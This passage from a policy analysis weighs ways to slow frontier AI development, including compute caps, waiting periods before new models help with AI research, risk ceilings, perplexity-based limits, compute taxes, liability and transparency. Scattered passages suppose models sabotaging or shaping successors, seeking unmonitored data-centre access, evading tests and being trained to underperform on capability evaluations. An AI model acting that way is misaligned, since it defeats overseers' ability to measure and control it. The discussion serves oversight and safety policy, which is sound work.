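The navies competed in cruisers instead. Articles XI and XII of the Washington treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. The largest cruiser allowed soon became the standard one. The US Congress authorised eight cruisers in December 1924. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on a cap in 1927, and Congress authorised another fifteen cruisers in February 1929. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 limited the United States to 18 large cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later.

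Article IX of the Washington Naval Treaty let countries convert a few capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and carriers later replaced battleships as the most important ships in a fleet. A developer that moves its chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning similarly puts capped hardware to a new use.

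In one respect, the comparison with the naval treaty makes a compute limit look more promising than it is, because battleships earned their owners no revenue. Most of a battleship's value depended on how many battleships other countries had, so a cap on every navy reduced the demand for ships as well as the supply. The treaty also saved governments money. An AI agreement could similarly reduce the rewards that come from rivalry, but paying customers would still want better models, and investors would still want a return on their chips.

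No shipyard could make a 10,000-ton cruiser the equal of a 35,000-ton battleship, so the most powerful ships stayed limited even when navies competed in cruisers instead. But a training run within a compute limit might produce a model as capable as those from today's largest runs within two or three years, if training methods keep improving at recent rates.

Compliance was easier to check in the 1920s because battleships, unlike chips, are too large to hide in an ordinary building. But the Washington Naval Treaty provided for no inspections, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers that exceeded its 10,000-ton limit.

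### Ozone and the price of a substitute

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, is an example of a limit that became less rewarding to break. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It originally froze the use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998.

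Governments went much further in 1990, when they agreed to end CFC production for most uses by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and could draw on a fund that paid their extra costs. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out expensive.

Substitutes made this affordable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out, and it could sell the replacements to the same customers. In the invented example, if something else could do the work of a $10 million unit of compute for $12 million, nobody would pay more than $12 million for the unit. The reward for breaking the limit would fall from $20 million to $2 million, and doubling demand wouldn't raise it.

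For AI, though, a substitute for compute can make things worse. CFCs were themselves the danger, and a refrigerator works just as well with another gas. AI is dangerous because of its capability, so a training method that reaches the same capability with less compute defeats the purpose of the limit. A helpful substitute would have to give customers what they want without the dangerous capability. Existing models, or specialised models for tasks such as drug discovery, might do this for some customers. Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. But customers have so far paid a great deal for each improvement, so existing models would probably reduce the reward for breaking a limit rather than remove it.

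Nvidia would also have far more reason to fight a cap on chip production than a limit on training. Under a training limit, it could keep selling chips for inference, much as DuPont could sell its new chemicals. A production cap would leave it with nothing comparable to sell.

CFCs also leave measurable evidence in the air. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. They detected the rise by sampling the air at stations far from any factory. A secret training run releases nothing so distinctive, so inspectors who suspected one would have to find the building where it was running.

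## Limits on how compute and AI models are used

A government could let companies keep their chips and continue serving customers, and restrict only the work that produces stronger models. Chipmakers and AI companies would have less reason to fight such a rule than a cap on hardware. However, chips would still accumulate, and regulators would have to know what companies do inside their data centres as well as which chips they own.

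In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several rules of this kind for American developers. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable models. The group wrote its response in about a week and calls it tentative, but it thinks the government could impose the simplest rule almost immediately.

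### A pause in which only customers use the chips

Under the simplest rule, a company may use its compute only to run inference for outside customers, and must leave idle any chips those customers don't need. Regulators would measure the share of compute that serves outside customers and require it to be 100%. Any training run would break the rule, so an auditor who found one would not have to work out its size.

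A company that expected the pause could generate a large stock of training data beforehand and train on it afterwards. During the pause, its engineers could keep finding ways to run models with less compute. That would also reduce the compute needed for later reinforcement learning (RL), because RL uses inference to generate a model's attempts at problems.

The pause would also stop any safety research that needs the company's chips. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt this research but expects auditors to have trouble distinguishing it from capabilities research. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume.

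### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

An allocation minimum requires a company to use at least a set share of its compute for a named purpose. The AI Futures Project suggests at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, so at most 5% could go toward making models more capable. That would be a drastic change for a company like Anthropic, which spent about 60% of its compute budget on research in 2025.

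Outside auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the shares. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might replace these audits if the penalties were harsh enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but thezvi judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting all of it, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. An auditor who can't see secret research would have trouble confirming how much compute it uses.

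A friendly outside company could help a developer get around the customer minimum. It could pay to run the developer's model, collect millions of attempts at programming problems, grade them and sell the results back as training data. The chips would be serving a paying customer the whole time. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on records of their customers' use.

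Developers could also exploit the unit in which the law measures compute. If the law counted chips, a developer could give customers its oldest ones and keep the newest for research. If it counted FLOP, a developer could run RL on far more than 5% of its chips, because RL probably gets fewer FLOP out of each chip. The law would also have to specify whether the chips that Google rents to Anthropic count toward Google's total or Anthropic's.

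Companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the 25% safety minimum, so the group would mostly not need auditors to judge what counts as safety research. A company that used that 25% for capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

Researchers may not want to run safety experiments on a company's production code if they have to publish that code, and experiments on other code may reveal less about the models people use. The AI Futures Project would start the minimum at 5%, let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details, and raise the minimum once the arrangement produced safety results without much gain in capability. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

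### Why a fixed share wears off

Companies will learn something about building better models even from published safety research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on them. In effect, 10% of a company's compute would go to capabilities research.

Suppose a company now spends half its compute on such research. Cutting the share to 10% is a fivefold cut. But research compute is the share multiplied by the total, and the total keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, as OpenAI's did through 2025, research compute after t months, relative to its level before the rule, is:

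research compute = 0.2 × 2^(t/6)

It returns to its old level after about 14 months, when 2^(t/6) reaches 5. The table also uses the assumption from Gan's model that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute.

| Months since the rule began | Research compute (1 = before the rule) | Pace with the rule | Pace without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 45% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.4 | 63% | 141% |
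| 14 | 1.0 | 100% | 224% |
| 24 | 3.2 | 179% | 400% |
| 36 | 12.8 | 358% | 800% |

The starting share, the doubling time and the square root are all assumptions. If total compute tripled each year instead, as the world's stock did in 2025, research compute would take almost 18 months to recover. As long as the stock keeps growing, research under a fixed share eventually regains the speed it had when the rule began, though it remains slower than it would be without the rule.

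The delay also can never exceed 14 months, because from month 14 onwards the company always has as much research compute as an unrestricted company had 14 months earlier. Progress that would have taken one year takes 20 months under the rule, a delay of about eight months. Two years' worth of progress arrives about 11 months late, and three years' worth about 13 months late.

The AI Futures Project criticizes its own proposal because fixed shares cause most of the delay early, while models are still fairly weak. The group would much rather have the delay later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

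Regulators could keep lowering the share. To hold research compute at a fifth of its old level, they would have to halve the 10% share every six months, to 5%, then 2.5%. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would have the same effect without repeated changes, though better algorithms would still weaken it. The AI Futures Project recommends measuring the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjusting the shares in response.

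Companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could catch this by briefly training a model on AI research tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability, and by using AI auditors to search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

A minimum for customers might even speed up the growth in compute that weakens it. A company forced to move chips from research to customers has more compute to sell. If the extra sales outweighed the fall in prices, the company could buy more chips, and its 10% would grow faster than in the table.

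### Keeping the newest models out of research

The AI Futures Project offers another rule as an alternative to the minimum shares. Under this rule, companies could not use an AI model in AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. They could still sell their newest models to customers and spend as much compute on research as they liked.

An auditor with access to the training records can easily check a model's age, but it is harder to decide whether the model is doing AI research. A new model that fixes a bug in the company's training software is clearly helping with that research, but one that answers an engineer's question about linear algebra might be helping too. The group expects auditors to learn to make these judgments with practice. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

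A company might also pass a new model's abilities to an old one by training the old model on the new model's outputs. The rule would have to restart the nine months whenever this happens, because the old model's age would then indicate little about its abilities.

The simple model below estimates how much a waiting rule would slow research. Suppose better AI models double the speed of research every d months. A company that must wait w months before using each new model works at the speed it would have had w months earlier without the rule, which is 2^(−w/d) times its current unrestricted speed.

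| Research speed doubles every | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | 9-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 97% | 84% | 59% |
| 6 months | 95% | 71% | 35% |
| 2 months | 85% | 36% | 4% |

The model leaves out the delay that slower research would cause to the next AI models, and it treats all of the speedup as coming from AI. But it shows why a waiting rule behaves differently from a fixed share. The 10% share in the earlier example holds research at 45% of its unrestricted pace however fast AI is improving. A nine-month wait slows research less than that while AI's contribution grows slowly, but more once research speed doubles in less than about eight months. In the AI Futures Project's own modelling, the nine-month rule also allows faster progress than minimum shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. The group still prefers a well-run ceiling on risk, which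 could slow companies even more selectively.

People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose such a rule, because they would expect it to have few downsides. The public would also get to use a model before the company used it for research, which would give society some time to react. A model disposed to sabotage its successor, or to train it to share its own goals, would have to wait months for the chance.

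### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a similar idea. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow their capability gains enough for work on risk to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a US law, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor with no human involvement.

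The proposed speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified government agency could extend the period. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait also gives people time to study a new model before it helps build another.

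Based on the figures in the table, Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would hardly slow research. METR's estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026 suggests a doubling time of a year or more. At that rate, even a 90-day wait would slow a company's research by no more than about a sixth. The wait would restrain companies much more if AI began to speed up research every few months, which is the case Amodei has in mind.

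A law would need to define "much more capable". A company could legally avoid the waiting period by releasing a series of models, each too small an improvement on the one before to trigger it. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period rather than with its immediate predecessor.

The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. That criticism is fair for the 14-day trial but applies less to the law Amodei wants, which would put evaluators inside every frontier company. Even with evaluators, the two kinds of work would be hard to separate, since a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety and also makes the model easier to sell.

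Other companies have no obligation to wait. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes in an account of the hostile reaction to the essay. Amodei answers that only a law can bind every company.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

All of these rules slow development whether or not it is dangerous at the time. The AI Futures Project thinks rules would ideally limit the danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate the probability that a company's work would cause a catastrophe over some coming period, and the government would require the company to keep that probability below a ceiling. The official figure would be a weighted average of the assessors' estimates, with each assessor's weight the same for every company.

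To illustrate how to choose the ceiling, the group supposes that AI developed at full speed would take a year and a half to go from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at almost every mental task. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%, and thinks a good risk regime could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

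The 1% monthly ceiling works as intended if the dangerous period still lasts 18 months. Three companies would then have 54 company-months of risk between them, and if each company-month carried an independent 1% chance, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%. But the regime is meant to slow companies down. If the period lasted 30 months instead, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% a month. The monthly ceiling therefore has to fall as the slowdown lengthens, or slower development could permit more total risk.

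The group calls even 1% enormously high. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But the group thinks AI companies might find 1% extremely hard to achieve during very rapid progress. They might need plans for what to do if a training run produced a more capable model than anyone expected, or if a model tried to get unmonitored access to the data centre. Assessors would also have to believe that managers would follow those plans.

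Under a risk ceiling, companies benefit from precautions that don't count under the other rules. For example, a company that catches a model trying to shape its successor would lower its assessed risk by withdrawing that model, which is better than continuing to use it more slowly. Companies might also agree to use safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute, since this would lower the assessed risk for all of them.

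The weakness is that nobody knows how to measure the risk. METR publishes reports on the dangers of companies' models but gives no numerical estimates. Two competent assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would work hard to persuade them that it was safe. A government could also use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked, which would be much harder under a rule that set the same percentage of compute for every company.

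Thezvi has a similar doubt about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He can't see how to specify a report that a company couldn't game, and points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own use. The AI Futures Project worries that a bad version of its ceiling could displace rules that are harder to game. It also notes that a near-term estimate may leave out the risk that a rival steals or distils the model, and that such an estimate gives companies little reason to fund safety research that would take years to produce results.

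### Limits on capability

A government could limit what models are able to do, an approach that falls between counting compute and judging risk. Amodei prefers this to a cap on the compute that companies devote to capabilities. UA.News reports that under his plan a regulator could block the training or use of a model beyond a given capability level if the company's safety measures had not kept up. He proposes no specific levels and would let an agency such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set them.

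A limit of this kind would not weaken as algorithms improved, because a better algorithm would only let a company reach the limit sooner and for less money. More companies could then reach it, so regulators would have more of them to watch.

Critics object to giving a regulator so much power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the officials in check. Le Pogam also argues that rules only the largest developers can afford would let them write the terms and shut others out. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so a small firm would not face the law's costs until it had a frontier model. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, doubts that Anthropic is capturing its regulator, because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is public.

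### Perplexity as a common measure

A capability limit needs a measure that companies can agree on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using how well a pre-trained model predicts text, which developers already track. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pre-training and that other methods mainly harness it. The measure should therefore be a good guide to what later training can get out of the model.

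A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, a developer takes N tokens of text that the model did not train on and notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

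OpenAI tested its models on text from its internal code. The table lists the scores from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* alongside the typical probability that a model with each score gives to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
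| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, with fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, with useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.7 | About 50% | New capabilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models get better at noticing when they are being tested. After reaching the milestone, developers could move to a further limit with its own milestone.

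The urgency comes from a sudden jump in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year when an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 produced one answer after another. Pachocki thinks pre-training research could see a similar jump as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably would not speed up enough to match it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the proposal did not include a first limit or a start date. Choosing a limit would be difficult because nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in thezvi's account. Pachocki concedes that this wasn't obvious in advance. A limit at 0.7 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities rather than a threshold set just below a known danger.

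Nobody knows the lowest score that a model could reach, either, because some of the text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if that floor were 0.6, but only about a sixth if it were 0.3. Pachocki warns that small improvements near the floor could mean large leaps in intelligence, so equal steps between limits might not be equally safe.

Comparing different companies' models is a more practical problem, and Microsoft has shown one way to solve it. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because both companies split text into the same tokens. For companies that don't, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead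 of per token. Those companies would also need test data that doesn't come from one competitor's code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may result from how the company measured its models, though thezvi doubts this.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score does not show that a model is accurate. The bigger problem for a limit is that perplexity can miss gains in capability. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would probably have permitted GPT-5.2, which scored about the same but is far more capable. Pachocki would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so their effectiveness would depend heavily on what else was measured.

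A company near a limit would also want its model to score worse, whereas companies usually want high scores on AI tests. The company could leave text resembling the test data out of pre-training and teach the model that material afterwards. Auditors could guard against this by keeping the test data secret, drawing it from many subjects and scoring the model again after later training.

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomes OpenAI's figures and calls perplexity a natural measure for limits in many kinds of pacing. Thezvi wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and notes that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has not named a concrete alternative. He argues that even scores that can't be compared between companies would be useful at first, because they would show how fast each company's models were improving.

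Developers can publish a score much more easily than they can agree to stop at one. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had accepted the limits when the proposal came out. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea again on 30 November, proposing adjustable limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They accept that a cautious company would lose ground to competitors that ignored the limits. But UA.News observes that, unlike Amodei, they do not explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

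## Proposals that change the incentives to build

Some proposals try to change what a company gains by racing ahead, without restricting compute or models directly. Governments could tax compute, make developers pay for the damage their models cause, or require them to publish their discoveries. They could also help rival companies or countries agree to slow down together.

### A tax on compute

Interest in taxing compute grew quickly in 2026. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying that only very select circles had discussed the idea half a year earlier. PYMNTS reports that Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, wants any revenue to go directly to ordinary people. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson as calling the tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation".

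Most American proposals aim to share AI's profits or protect households, so any slowing of frontier AI development would be a side effect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public investment fund. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

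A tax meant to slow AI capabilities would make compute expensive enough that developers bought less of it, trained smaller models and ran fewer experiments. Without any rule, the hypothetical developer described earlier buys 100 units of compute at $10 million each. It would take a tax of $20 million a unit to reduce its purchases to 50 units, the same number it would buy under a cap of 50. The tax and the cap would have different effects when customers' demand changes.

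| Demand | Units bought under a $20 million tax | Units bought under a cap of 50 | Tax needed to hold the developer to 50 units ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| As first assumed | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Double | 88 | 50 | 50 |
| Four times | 106 | 50 | 110 |

If demand doubles twice, the taxed developer uses more compute than it did before the tax. Revenue at the leading developers has been growing several-fold a year, so a rate set in one budget could be far too low by the next. But a tax is easier to enforce than a cap in a boom, because hiding a unit saves at most the $20 million tax, while the reward for breaking the cap rises to $50 million when demand doubles.

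Actual proposals are much smaller. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes one that would charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to curb carbon emissions and air pollution. If 1,000 H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, including cooling, the charge would add roughly $0.6 million to a $10 million unit, and the developer in the example would buy 98 units instead of 100.

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that slowing AI and raising revenue are conflicting goals, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money. In the invented example, revenue peaks at $1 billion a year, when the tax has halved the developer's compute, and the goals conflict only beyond that point. A tax high enough to cut the developer to 10 units would raise only $360 million. A government that had come to rely on the $1 billion would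 have a reason not to raise the tax further.

The effect of a tax also depends on what is taxed. *Position* (2026) favours taxing the tokens a model produces, and objects to a FLOP tax because a more efficient model could halve a company's bill while doing the same work for customers. That is a defect in a tax meant to replace lost wages, but a token tax looks worse for slowing capabilities, since it would apply to running models for customers and leave training untaxed. A company might then move chips from customers to research. A FLOP tax would cover training, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold improvement a year, the tax bill for training a model of a given capability would fall by nine-tenths in a year.

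Critics mostly object to the cost and to the risk that companies would leave. According to PYMNTS, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo told the Wall Street Journal that more expensive computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and that heavy taxation could push AI development overseas. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, also expects investment to move abroad. In the earlier example, the developer could get chips abroad for $18 million a unit, including the cost of moving, so any tax above $8 million a unit would make moving cheaper than staying. If one country set a tax high enough to halve a developer's compute, the developer might therefore move abroad instead.

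### Whether a price or a cap does less damage

Governments have to set a tax or a cap before they know what compute will be worth. With a tax, they know what companies will pay per unit but not how much compute companies will use, while with a cap they know the quantity but not what going without more will cost companies.

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which of these mistakes costs less. His answer compares two slopes. One is how quickly the value of another unit falls as a company gets more of them. The other is how quickly the harm from another unit rises. When both are straight lines:

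Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2 × c²)

Here Δ is the expected advantage of a tax over a cap, c is how quickly the value of each further unit of compute falls, and b is how quickly the harm from each further unit rises. The variance σ² measures how wrong the government is likely to be about the value of compute. The tax is better if c is larger than b, and the cap is better if b is larger. Greater uncertainty makes the choice between them matter more but doesn't change which is better.

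In the invented example, each further unit is worth $0.4 million less than the one before, so c is 0.4. If the 50th unit does $20 million of harm, the best quantity on the government's forecast is 50 units, and the $20 million tax and the cap of 50 both achieve it. If every unit turns out to be worth $8 million more than forecast, the taxed developer buys 70 units and the capped one still buys 50. The table compares the quantity under each rule with the best quantity.

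| Added harm from each further unit ($ million) | Best quantity | Yearly loss under the tax ($ million) | Yearly loss under the cap ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 4 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 55 | 180 | 20 |

The strain on electricity and water probably resembles the first row, because a data centre's thousandth chip uses about as much as its first. A tax suits that kind of harm. The economic case for capping compute is that catastrophic risk may resemble the second row, since a model slightly above some level of capability could be far more dangerous than one slightly below it.

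The case for a fixed limit over a tax is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows at what level of compute the harm starts to rise steeply. If that point could lie anywhere between the limit Miotti and Wasil propose and the one Aguirre proposes, the expected harm rises gradually across that range, which favours a tax.

The formula also assumes that a surprise in demand is unrelated to the harm. For AI, a jump in what models can do would probably raise both the price customers will pay and the danger. A fixed tax would then let developers buy more compute just as the danger increased.

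A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI with a tax, argues that a uniform tax per FLOP would charge the leader too little and the followers too much, because the first company to train a more capable model creates more risk than the companies that later match it. A uniform carbon tax, by contrast, charges motorists fairly because each does about the same harm to the climate.

Weitzman's rule needs more information than regulators usually have. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, argues that a regulator who knows the average harm from a product, but not which users cause most of it, can best limit the worst possible result by capping quantity. The most harmful users may be the ones who want the product most, and a tax would drive them out last. Kang doesn't discuss AI, and judging a policy by its worst result favours caution. But the argument fits frontier developers well,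 since those most willing to pay for compute are also closest to building something dangerous.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each jurisdiction should still use the 1974 rule to choose between a tax and a cap, applying it to its own slopes, as long as surprises in one jurisdiction are independent of those in another. That condition probably fails for AI, because a breakthrough raises demand everywhere. In addition, if a country counted only the harm to itself, the marginal harm it counted would rise less steeply than the world's, and it might choose a tax where the world needed a cap.

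### Tradable allowances

In a cap-and-trade scheme for pollution, a government limits total emissions, hands out or sells allowances, and lets companies trade them, which puts a price on emitting. Bornstein and Bedi proposed such a scheme for AI in January 2026, but their aims are to improve efficiency, cut emissions, and help academics and small companies compete. Their scheme covers only inference because they think a cap on all computing would harm research.

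Each company would receive free allowances according to this formula:

allowance = company's own computing × benchmark energy per FLOP × adjustment factor

Suppose a company performs 100 units of computing and uses one unit of energy for each. If the benchmark is 0.9 and the adjustment factor is 1, it gets 90 allowances. It must become more efficient, buy ten allowances from someone else, or do less computing. But if it doubles its computing, its later allocations double too. A company can therefore grow without limit as long as it keeps up with the benchmark.

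Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model use fewer FLOP under the scheme. If an allowance for one FLOP costs as much as performing it, and performance improves in proportion to computing, usage falls by 29%. This reduction comes entirely from the price of allowances, as it would under a tax, so the size of a company's allowance doesn't affect it. The price would stay above zero only if allowances were scarce. Bornstein and Bedi also treat each company's allowance as fixed in the proof, although under their formula more computing now earns more allowances later.

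To restrain capabilities, a scheme would have to cover training and fix the total amount of compute. Even then, the leading developer would probably outbid everyone else for allowances, so the largest training run could grow while total compute stayed constant. Pollution markets don't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, whereas compute is more dangerous in that developer's hands. Bornstein and Bedi would also let companies save unused allowances for later years. If the scheme covered training, a company could build up a compute overhang in saved allowances and use them all at once.

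### Liability and insurance

Liability can reduce the profit a developer expects from a model. If courts made developers pay for all the harm their models caused, a developer would weigh that expected cost against expected sales and might delay or abandon a dangerous project. Insurance would bring the cost forward. Before any harm occurred, the developer would have to pay a premium or persuade an insurer that its precautions were adequate.

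The threat of liability weakens when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $100 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's market value when it listed, could lose at most that amount. Its own expected loss is therefore at most $15 billion, or 15% of the total. Compulsory insurance could cover more of the damage if insurers were willing to offer it, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Assessors under the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling would have the same problem.

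Bornstein and Bedi mention a variant that avoids waiting for the courts. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. They also describe a proposal by Dean Ball under which companies that chose to meet safety standards certified by private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over misuse. Ball's proposal might make companies more careful, but it would also lower the cost of releasing a powerful model.

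There is little evidence that liability would slow frontier development. A developer can often lower its legal risk by adding safeguards while still training the next model on schedule, which may improve safety but does not slow capability growth. If a company uses a model only for its own research, courts would also struggle to put a price on the model's risk until it harms someone outside the company.

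### Publishing every discovery

Plan A would remove much of the reward for a private discovery by making companies share it. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes companies doing their research in special data centres that would publish almost all of their code, experiments and algorithms. Anyone could buy compute there and study unfinished models with the same access as a company's own researchers. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo lists transparency second among the plan's principles, after buying time.

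Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret. To protect them, the data centres would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte a second and copy everything sent to a public database. At that rate, a thief who took over the whole channel would need about 12 days to remove a one-terabyte model. By design, an algorithm that fits in a short document would get out immediately.

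Research into models that reason in internal codes nobody can read is the clearest example of how incentives would change. Many researchers would rather avoid such models, but each company fears that a rival will build one first. If every company could see its rivals' work, none would need to start such research as a precaution, and none could keep the advantage to itself if it succeeded. The plan treats this transparency as a second layer of defence behind direct limits on algorithmic progress.

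Publication would remove only part of the reward, though. In the invented example, a method that got 10% more work from each chip was worth $145 million a year to a developer capped at 50 units. If 60% of that came from rivals' customers, as in the earlier example, the developer would lose that share once everyone had copied the method, but would still gain $58 million a year. The developer might prefer to let another company pay for the research, which would slow progress further. Companies could also keep competing through secret data.

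The drawback is that secret projects also learn from the published work. The plan's very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them. If legal developers improved their algorithms tenfold in a year, and the 67% is measured on a logarithmic scale, a secret project would gain an almost fivefold improvement without doing the research itself. The plan's main remedy is to have researchers make fewer discoveries, which again requires a direct limit.

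The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend that the United States unilaterally publish all its research. Doing so could help China catch up, unless Chinese companies were going to steal the algorithms anyway.

### Agreements between companies

A company can lose much less by obeying a limit that its rivals also obey than by holding back alone, so rivals have a reason to slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei asks companies in democratic countries to coordinate in this way. They might agree that a model able to break into software at a certain success rate must pass particular alignment tests before they develop it further. They might also limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

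American antitrust law is an obstacle. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. If the agreement's sole purpose is to restrict output, it is illegal per se, meaning the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. If the restriction supports a legitimate joint project, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

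Safety is a poor defence under the first standard. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Suspicion of a joint safety pause is also reasonable, because companies that hold back supply together can charge more, and the pause may look much like a cartel from outside. Holland & Knight thinks companies would be legally safer if they funded safety research jointly and set their own development schedules. That would avoid much of the legal risk because the companies would not be agreeing to slow down.

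The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection from antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. The Institute for Progress criticises a bill that would let AI companies share information about attempts to copy their models, because companies could probably use the bill's protection only after a long and expensive stage of a lawsuit. An equally weak waiver for pacing might not persuade a company's lawyers to approve an agreement.

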